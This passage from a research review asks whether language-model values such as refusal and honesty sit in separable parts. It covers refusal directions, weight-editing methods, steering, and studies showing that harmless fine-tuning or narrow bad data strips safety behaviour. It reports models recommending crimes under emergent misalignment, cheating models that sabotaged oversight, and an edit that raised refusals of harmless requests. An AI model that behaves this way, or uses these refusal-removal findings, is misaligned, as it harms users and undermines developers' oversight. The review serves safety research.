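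Removing the directions was no more selective. The same group fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions. The models became less harmful but also lost much of what they had learned about mathematics.

The results also gave no sign that safety had its own directions somewhere else. Alignment training makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so if safety had its own region, both should change it, and their changes should overlap more with each other than with the changes from learning mathematics. But the changes from harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with those from mathematics. When the researchers trained models specifically on safe answers, those changes also overlapped more with the changes from mathematics than with those from harmful fine-tuning.

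Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar lack of separation in activations. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes shared no more of their main directions with each other than with mathematics prompts. Despite the apparent conflict, this doesn't rule out a single direction that controls refusal, because their measure of overlap can easily miss one direction. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts each produce activity along 100 main directions and share 99 of them. The overlap is 0.99, even if the remaining direction controls refusal completely.

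The group argues that the two findings are compatible. A direction can control refusal at one layer in one version of a model without being part of a region that survives further training. The refusal direction is evidence of local control, but defences that protect a fixed set of directions also need those directions to remain stable.

### Refusal and values

Even a perfectly separate mechanism for refusal might not contain a value. Several findings suggest that refusal is too narrow to count as one.

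Refusal depends partly on the form of the question. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes tests with questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Erasing the refusal direction made a Llama model less likely to refuse when it had to write out an answer, but hardly affected its choices when the same questions were multiple-choice. Arditi and colleagues cite a complementary result, in which a direction derived from multiple-choice answers changed refusals in that format but not in longer replies. A general concern about harm seems unlikely to need a different direction for each format, although it might still lead a model to treat the formats differently, since a single letter gives a dangerous user less help than an explanation.

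Refusing is also separate from recognising harm. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. When certain prompts tricked a model into complying, its activations could still mark the request as harmful. Joad and colleagues cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who draw a similar distinction between detecting harm and carrying out a refusal. Strengthening only the refusal mechanism would make the model decline more often without improving its judgement about what is harmful, and the yoga example is an extreme case of this.

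However, Arditi and colleagues note that the meaning of the refusal direction is unclear and that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger". If so, it would be closer to a value, or at least to a concept that a value depends on. Researchers could test this by checking whether erasing the direction also makes a model less careful when there is nothing to refuse.

There is a little evidence of this kind for honesty. Erasing the refusal direction consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Refusal and honesty might share some mechanisms, but the scores might also have dropped because many of the questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which models often refuse to discuss.

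Across seven models, erasing the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the older kind of direction. At least some of the apparent link between refusal and honesty therefore came from an imprecise choice of direction.

Researchers have also looked for directions for broader traits. Wollschläger and colleagues mention earlier work on truthfulness, honesty and fairness, and Joad and colleagues mention directions for flattery and for corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to accept correction. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a general method for finding such a direction from a description of a trait. The method compares a model's activations when it is instructed to show the trait with its activations when it is instructed to show the opposite. The main examples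 were malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Pushing the activations along one of these directions produced the trait in answers to many different questions.

Malice is closer to a value than refusal is, because it can appear in advice about almost anything. The result is still mainly evidence of reliability. Pushing against a trait while the model ran could reduce its general ability, so the effect was not fully local. The directions also come from telling a model to act in a certain way, so they may represent the character it is playing instead of the dispositions it has without such instructions. Similarly, a direction that tracks whether a statement is honest could help a model lie as easily as tell the truth.

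Researchers have studied care for other people much less than refusal or honesty. The social-reasoning tasks that Han and colleagues used don't measure it, since a manipulative model could do as well on them as a kind one. Narrow training on bad behaviour sometimes makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which is indirect evidence of a broad disposition. This would be hard to explain if every behaviour had its own mechanism, but it doesn't show where the shared mechanism is.

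### No stable region, or methods too weak to find it

One of the two main explanations for the failure to find a stable safety region is that none exists. Li and colleagues suggest that safety may be spread across the network, with different parts active for different inputs, or that other neurons may take over when some are frozen. The failed freezing test and the dormant refusal features both fit this explanation. So does the finding that the directions changed most by alignment training strengthen the effect of later training, whether that training teaches mathematics or harmful answers.

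The other explanation is that the region exists but current methods locate it badly. Most score weights one at a time, which works poorly for features that depend on many weights together. Better searches have already improved the results for activations. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced side effects by searching for precise control, and Joad and colleagues found a far more general refusal direction by mixing different kinds of refusal. Li and colleagues also allow that a safety region may have no exact boundary, in which case we should expect low overlap at its edges.

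More data of the same kind probably won't settle whether a model's values sit in a separable part. In the SafeNeuron experiment, the region seemed stable until researchers added a data set from another source. A stronger test would search with questions from many sources and formats, then check whether the resulting region also controls behaviour on questions unlike any of them. If broader searches kept converging on a small region with few side effects, the problem would be today's methods. If the region kept growing until it included much of what the model needs for ordinary tasks, the values would seem to be distributed through the model.

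At present, the first explanation fits weights better and the second fits activations better. Researchers have not found a set of weights that reliably controls refusal, does little else and stays the same when the questions change. Directions in activations come closer, since they control refusal in many models with modest side effects, and different kinds of refusal share a component. Neither result is much evidence about values such as honesty or care. The models studied were also fairly small, mostly with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and researchers don't know whether larger models separate these functions more cleanly or have more backups.

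## Changing values by editing one part of a model

A model's goal would be easiest to change if it were stored in one place and the rest of the model read it from there. A satnav stores its destination this way. Its route-finding program uses the map and traffic data to plan a route to whatever address is entered, so replacing the address changes every later instruction, and nothing else has to be edited. A developer could correct a model of this kind with one small edit, even if the rest of it had no modular structure.

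### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth, who mentored the AI Safety Camp team, made a similar proposal, called "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It assumes that a capable AI would form an internal concept of something that would be a good goal for it, such as human values or what its user intends. It also assumes that the AI would develop a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it, and which would work just as well with a different goal. A developer with good enough tools for reading the network would find both and make the concept the search's goal.

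The developer might have to combine several of the AI's concepts to specify the target, and might have to repeat the retargeting throughout training. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in those concepts than "human values". The method is meant to make a system pursue the goal its developers chose, but it doesn't help them choose a good one. Wentworth therefore didn't think it robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

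The second premise is more disputed. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one commenter argued that pure search is too slow. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may compare only ten, in which case most of its skill is in coming up with those ten. If that skill is specific to the old goal, changing how the model chooses among the plans won't achieve much. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the shortcuts would be useless.

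Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a rough estimate of how far there is to go, and the same method works for any other destination. The disagreement is therefore partly about modularity, since retargeting requires a system's skill at reaching goals to be largely separate from the goals.

### Many tendencies instead of one goal

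Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner developed in 2022, instead holds that training builds up many tendencies, or "shards", each active in particular situations. A person might reach for sweets when they are in sight and work harder when a friend is watching, without either habit serving some overall goal. Similarly, a language model might learn to please users in conversation and to make tests pass when it writes code. If the model's values are the combined effect of such tendencies, a developer would have to strengthen or weaken them one by one rather than overwrite a single entry.

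Turner supervised a small test of these ideas. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

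In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the network reached the cheese 71% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for walking distance, so seeing cheese nearby seems to activate the tendency to pursue it, roughly as shard theory would predict.

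About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, each roughly a map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, the activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers set a single activation in one grid, out of 32,768 activations at that stage, to a high value. The network then often headed for the matching place in the maze instead of the real cheese.

Mini and colleagues measured how well this worked by calculating the average probability that the network would take each correct step on the direct route to a target. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it could still recover from a mistake. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also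 track the cheese. The edit worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the corner, and failed for some.

The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to pursue the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right-hand corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects without interference, so the two tendencies seem fairly separate.

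It is less clear that any of these edits changed a goal. The 11 grids record where the cheese is, and subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. The edited network may still have been seeking cheese, but in the wrong place.

### The steps of a local edit

Local edits to language models usually begin by locating the part to change. Zhang and colleagues' survey of such methods covers locating first, then intervening. The best-studied edits change facts, such as making a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

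Causal tracing is a common method for locating the fact. The developer runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves its activations. In a second run, the developer adds random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers "Paris". The developer then copies the saved activations into the second run, a few layers at a time. If copying one set brings back "Paris", those activations carry the fact.

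A method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a model's weights by adding a matrix of the form uvᵀ to one of its weight matrices, where u and v are lists of numbers. The list v determines which inputs trigger the edit, and u determines what the edit adds to the matrix's output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, which holds about 67 million weights, u and v together contain only about 20,000 numbers.

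The developer then checks that the model answers "Rome", including when the question is worded differently. Finally, the developer checks that the edit changed nothing else, so the model should still place the Louvre in Paris and do as well as before on general tests. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) calls these three requirements acquisition, transfer and boundedness. All three are harder to check for a value than for a fact, because a value affects far more situations.

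The experiments with refusal directions and persona vectors changed a model's activations instead of its weights, a method called steering. Steering takes little compute and is easy to undo, but the developer has to apply it every time the model runs, and it affects every token, even when the behaviour isn't relevant.

*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out that the two approaches are closely related. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to how active the neuron is. Changing the weights that set this direction is a form of steering that applies only when the neuron is active.

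### From steering to a weight edit

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns steering directions into weight edits. For safety, the steering direction was the difference between a model's average activations when it refused harmful requests and when it answered harmless ones. The method gives each attention head and neuron its own edit of the form uvᵀ. The edit changes the component's output only along the steering direction, and has the most effect on inputs where the component already affects that direction most.

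The strength of each edit depends on g, the cosine similarity between the steering direction and the part's average output:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control how many parts change and by how much. For example, if ρ is 0.2 and α is 0.8, any part with g between −0.16 and 0.16 is unchanged. A head with a g of 0.2 gets an edit of strength 1, which reinforces its contribution to refusal, while one with a g of −0.18 gets an edit of strength −0.5, which suppresses its opposition to refusal.

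Sun and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests that two attack methods had modified to make models comply. They measured general ability as average accuracy on commonsense questions, school mathematics and programming. The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model were:

| Change to the model | Harmful requests refused (%) | General accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 51.8 |
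| Steering, strength 0.5 | 74.3 | 50.4 |
| Steering, strength 1.0 | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| Steering, strength 2.0 | 57.7 | 23.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |

No amount of steering brought refusals above 80%, and the strongest steering reduced them, probably because it damaged the model too much. After the weight edit, the model refused nearly everything, but its general accuracy fell by 16 points. Moderate steering lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so it might be the better choice for a developer who needs only a modest improvement. On a smaller model from the Qwen family, the edit raised refusals from 73.9% to 98.2%, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. Steering that reduced accuracy by the same amount brought refusals to 85.4%.

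The edit was also more selective than steering. Before the edit, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused 60.1% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Afterwards, it refused 66.4% of them and 88.1% of the harmful requests. When steering caused about as many unnecessary refusals (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of the harmful requests. But refusing two-thirds of these harmless requests still shows poor judgement about harm, which the edit made slightly worse.

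The method also raised a Llama 3 model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 40.3% to 53.1%, but its general accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.7%.

The successful edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while edits that shortened a model's reasoning changed many neurons across many layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that different parts of the network control these behaviours. They also adapted AlphaEdit, a method for changing facts, to edit a single layer of the smaller Llama 2 model, but refusals barely changed (from 49.9% to 50.3%). The best-known experiments on editing cast doubt on inferring from such results that refusal is located in the heads that Steer2Edit found.

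### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could already state correctly. For each fact, they measured how strongly each of several layers carried it, then used ROME to replace the fact at each of those layers in turn.

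Tracing which layers carry a fact barely helped predict how well edits to that fact would work. In layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

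One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for a fact's location to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained less of the variation. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, for which location might seem to matter more. In all these tests, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

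Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over several layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They tested only short English prompts and fairly small models, and warn that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found a similar result for something closer to a value. Earlier researchers had identified 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Steering these heads made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch steered 16 random heads in the same way, there was often no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the 16 identified heads.

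Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple steering vectors with the best edits that training could find, still confined to the chosen heads. Edits to the 16 identified heads now worked about as well as training attention weights across the whole model to favour truthful answers, but so did edits to the random heads. They also tried 24 single heads at random and found five that each worked as well on their own, none of which had stood out in the original search. If that sample is typical, roughly 200 of the model's heads would work as well.

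The random heads had seemed unimportant because the first edits to them were poor. The same could be true of the parts that Steer2Edit left alone, since its scoring rule favours parts that already contribute to the behaviour. Sun and colleagues didn't compare their edits to the chosen heads with the best possible edits elsewhere.

Newer studies differ on how much locating a fact helps to edit it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models that write by filling in hidden words instead of working from left to right. In one, the layers that carried facts were also the best to edit (correlation 0.98). In the other, edits worked well across a much broader range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. Three methods of locating facts agreed closely in both models, so poor locating can't explain the difference. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large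 Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that causal tracing helped to choose where to edit models that process speech. Locating a fact can therefore help to edit it, but researchers can't yet assume that it will in a new model.

### Edits guided by a model's decisions

Analysing the mechanism behind a behaviour more carefully might make edits more reliable. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tried this on models that ask unnecessary questions. In their tests, a user might ask the model to send the draft addressed to Sam. When there was only one such draft, four of the five models studied usually asked which draft the user meant instead of sending it.

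In all five models, the researchers found a direction that controlled whether the model asked or acted. Changing the activations along it turned 72–100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, while random directions almost never did. Four of the models already represented the request as clear, but changing that representation had no effect on what they did. Trying to improve how these four recognised ambiguity would therefore have targeted a part that already worked. The effective edit changed the decision to ask or act, whereas in the maze network, changing the represented location of the cheese was enough to redirect behaviour.

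Making the change permanent was much harder. Zavattari and colleagues fine-tuned each model on corrected examples, changing only the layers their experiments had implicated, and compared this with unrestricted fine-tuning on the same examples. The local edit reliably did better in one model, where unrestricted fine-tuning also suppressed questions the model should have asked. Unrestricted fine-tuning did better in three models, and in the fifth the local edit passed on some runs and failed on others.

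The researchers had written a rule to predict which models would suit a local edit. It failed on the first new family of models, and a revised rule failed too. So even when researchers find a direction that controls a decision, they can't yet tell whether a local change to the weights will work. The behaviour tested was also very narrow, and the environment was deliberately simple.

### Carrying an edit over to related cases

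An edit changes a model's values only if it also affects situations that the developer didn't include in the edit. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested this with about 1,200 edits to moral judgements, mainly in GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. Each edit replaced an ordinary judgement with an unusual one. For example, the model might learn to complete "cheating on an exam demonstrates" with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

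ROME succeeded almost every time with the original wording. When Ripa and Davies changed only the verb, for example from "demonstrates" to "exemplifies", its score fell from 1.0 to 0.79. When they reworded the action, for example to "bending the rules during an exam", it fell to 0.27. The edit had mostly changed what the model said about a particular phrase, partly because ROME uses the representation of that phrase to trigger the edit.

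LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged, scored 0.86 on the reworded actions. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral judgement may be more widely distributed than factual knowledge. But ROME's dependence on exact phrases is enough to explain much of the gap. None of the methods seemed to disturb other judgements much, although Ripa and Davies consider their test of side effects limited. Their tests don't show whether a model that calls cheating creative would be more likely to help someone cheat.

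*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) describes attempts to edit a model so that it evaluates work as a particular expert would. The edits could produce small, useful shifts, but often worked poorly when the expert's judgement was far from the model's own. Editing may therefore work worst when a model's values are badly wrong, which is when a developer is most likely to want it.

Developers would probably also need many edits to correct a broad value. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* cites four studies from 2024 on repeated or large-scale editing. They found problems including damage to earlier edits and general knowledge, weaker safety behaviour, and collapse of the whole model. Each edit may look harmless when the developer tests it alone.

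### What a successful edit shows about modularity

A successful edit shows that changing a part can change a behaviour, but not that the behaviour depended on that part before the edit. A strong enough signal from one part can override what many others have written to the residual stream, so edits to many different parts can change the same behaviour, including parts where it didn't originate.

To show that a value is located in a module, an experimenter would also have to compare the best edit to that module with the best edits to other parts of the same size. If the other edits work just as well, as they did for truthfulness in Wang and Veitch's experiment, the module edit's success is not evidence that the value is located there. A failed edit is only weak evidence that the value is elsewhere, because editing randomly chosen attention heads seemed ineffective in the same experiment until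 Wang and Veitch found better edits.

A developer may therefore be able to change a behaviour without finding a module for it. Similarly, in the toy model, the right combination of changes can separate two traits even when both depend on every parameter. But an override can leave the old mechanism intact. The model will then behave as the developer wants only when something triggers the override, and a different wording may bring the old behaviour back.

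## What further training does to a model's values

Developers often keep training a model after aligning it, for example on insurance letters, medical notes or their own code. If the model's values are in a separable part, this training should not change them, since writing a better insurance letter doesn't require a different attitude to honesty. In the toy model, this is the case where the coupling c is 0, so training on the capability never changes the value.

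### When an update misses the values

A single weight matrix shows when the prediction should hold. Suppose the matrix W turns an input a into an output Wa. Ruscio and Thompson start from the fact that each token contributes the product δaᵀ to the gradient, where δ records how the error would change with each number in the output. One training step of size η therefore changes W by −ηδaᵀ, and the matrix's response to some other input h changes by

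ΔW h = −ηδ (a · h)

Suppose a comes from an insurance letter and h from a request for help with fraud. If the two are at right angles, a · h is zero, and training on the letter can't change what this matrix does with the request. If both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1, the matrix's output for the request changes a tenth as much as its output for the letter. The step also doesn't change the matrix if δ is zero, which happens when the matrix's output makes no difference to the error on the new data.

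In practice, the inputs overlap, because activations tend to be large along the same few directions whatever the text. Ruscio and Thompson measured how much of the change from alignment training lay in the 50 main directions of the activations, for the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to. The share was about twice what a random change would have. It was also above the random level late in pretraining and under each of three training objectives, so the excess didn't depend on alignment training. But in a model with 4,096 dimensions, twice the random share is only about 2.4% of the change.

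Leaving the parameters that encode a value unchanged may also not be enough to preserve it. Training can still change the inputs to those parameters or how later layers use their output, which would explain why freezing safety-critical weights failed to preserve refusals in Wei and colleagues' test.

One might still expect accidental damage to be rare in a model with billions of parameters. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, set out this argument before rejecting it. They approximate the damage to a safety skill as

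damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here Δθ is the change in all the parameters, and the matrix F records how strongly small changes affect the model's answers to safety-related prompts. If only d of the n directions affect those answers, about d/n of a random change's squared length lies in them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion parameters, that is one part in seven million.

But training doesn't move in a random direction, or even in a straight line. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, both starting at 0. Safety depends only on y, with damage ½λy², and the error on the new task is −x − kxy, where λ and k are positive constants. At first, only x affects the error, so training doesn't change y. Once x has grown, raising y also reduces the error, so training raises y too. After a short time t, x is about t, y is about kt²/2, and the damage is about λk²t⁴/8, so training for twice as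 long causes about 16 times the damage.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which early damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. A defence that removes the safety-sensitive part of each update would therefore have to keep re-estimating which directions are sensitive.

The proof applies only if there is some coupling like k, and measuring that in a language model still takes too much compute. The experiments instead used a simpler score for how much the finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. This score mostly separated the data sets that did a lot of damage from those that did little with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA.

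### Safety loss after harmless training

The first clear evidence against the prediction came in 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary requests and answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). After one pass through the Alpaca data set, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and the smallest Llama 2 chat model's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A second data set, Dolly, had similar effects.

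Both models lost more of their caution about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than about other subjects. This could mean that the models had partly separate ways of refusing different kinds of request, as some of Li and colleagues' searches for safety regions also suggested. But Qi and colleagues point out that the original safety training may have covered some subjects better than others.

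Newer models can lose their refusals even faster. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models extra safety training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until the models gave no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca.

| Model and extra safety examples | Unsafe after 100 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning (%) | Same, LoRA (%) | Unsafe after 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning (%) | Same, LoRA (%) |
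|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 256 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 256 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 10,000 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

The training method matters a great deal. LoRA protected the Qwen models almost completely at first, but the protection weakened as the data grew. The full fine-tuning was also fairly aggressive, with a learning rate two and a half times as high as in Qi and colleagues' main Llama 2 experiments and much smaller batches. Qi and colleagues had linked both higher learning rates and smaller batches to greater safety loss. So 100 harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals, but gentler training might remove fewer.

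Refusal was more fragile than general knowledge, though how much more depended on the model. After further training on 100 examples, the Llama model with 256 safety examples fell from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, so it lost about a third of its lead over guessing. The matching Qwen model lost only 3 points on MMLU while its unsafe answers rose from 0% to 72.4%, which is much better evidence that the training weakened safety specifically.

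Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few examples that happened to push against safety caused the damage. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those from harmful training data. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, this reduced unsafe answers from 83% to 54% with one selection method and to 62% with another. Much of the damage remained, as one would expect if the direction of the updates changes during training.

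These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured refusal, which is narrower than a value. Broader changes in character are better evidence about values, and researchers have produced them by training models on surprisingly narrow data.

### Narrow faults and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning users about the security flaws. The model then began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 that Betley's group had fixed in advance.

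When the group presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests the model had learned from the apparent intent behind the code, not just from the code itself. But this effect may depend on the model. In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time.

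The broad effect doesn't depend on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each data set made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

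The same team also found the effect in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. In the earlier experiments, another model, instructed to be wrong, had written the bad answers, so the trained model might have picked up a general malice from their style. A score carries far less information than a written answer, yet rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in one subject also made it misbehave in others.

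Training data that is only partly bad can still make a model misaligned. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code. In more realistic training, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed no broad misalignment on the main test, but they were more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often.

### One mechanism with many effects

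To find out why narrow data had such broad effects, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions, and pushed the original model's activations along each one. The feature with the strongest effect on misbehaviour, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in text quoting morally dubious characters. Pushing the original model along this feature produced malicious answers, and pushing misaligned models the other way suppressed such answers.

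Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining, including malicious ones. A malicious speaker is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening the feature for that kind of speaker makes the training answers more probable, but it also changes the model's answers on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. They traced the features that controlled misbehaviour back to web text and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

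Nadaf tested more directly whether the mechanism exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the Qwen model identical answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in the model's activations lay in much the same few directions for four unrelated subjects. Erasing those directions during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

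Like refusal, these directions are easier to isolate in the activations than in the weights. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along them, the rate hardly changed (26.6%, compared with 26.7%). Subtracting them from the weights after training didn't work either, because they made up only 0.3% of the total weight change.

Training could in principle teach a model only to give bad medical advice. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models learn a broader change instead because training finds it more easily. For example, suppose each unit of a general "bad adviser" feature improves the fit to the training data by 1, and each unit of a feature specific to bad medical advice improves it by 0.3. Gradient descent changes each feature in proportion to its effect, so the general one moves more than three times as far and accounts for 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 92%,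 of the improvement. If all the training data are medical, nothing in them penalises the general feature's effect on other subjects.

This is a problem for the original prediction. Bad medical advice and bank robbery are unrelated subjects, but whether an adviser would recommend either depends on whether the adviser cares about the user. Because a value like this affects so many kinds of behavior, a great deal of training data will tend to strengthen or weaken it. Keeping the value in a compact module doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because a small change to the module then affects everything that depends on it. Structural separation protects a value only from training data that the model would fit equally well if the value changed.

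Different kinds of bad data may not all change the same mechanism, though. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. The directions from bad medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Erasing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas erasing the model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%.

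The broad change was also less uniform than a single switch would produce. Li, Dai and colleagues asked fine-tuned models 822 questions and used the original model's activations to measure how far each question was from the fine-tuning data. Answers tended to be less malicious the further the question was from that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This figure overstates how predictable individual answers are, because the analysis averaged groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer with the strongest relationship. Still, models told to act as an evil character showed no such consistent pattern.

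Changing the format of the data but not its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Narrow training therefore seems to affect several overlapping mechanisms, each with wide but uneven influence.

### Old mechanisms under a thin change

If narrow data can change a compact mechanism, a small amount of good data should be able to reverse the change. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although on a wider set of tests some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original levels.

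Recoveries like this can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to realign almost at once, largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that several common remedies, including later training on good data, hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data. A quick recovery can therefore be another shallow change added on top of the first.

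Similarly, a model's internal signal for refusing harmful requests seems to survive harmless fine-tuning, even when the model starts to comply with them. Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which estimates what a model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusing a harmful request still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

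Some of the other evidence is weaker. Copying the final-layer activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the final layers cause the change. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would restore the refusal wherever the change had occurred. Starting the fine-tuned model's reply with "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe answers, in one case from 85.7% to 34.9%, but this is hard to interpret too, because almost any language model will tend to follow an apology with a refusal.

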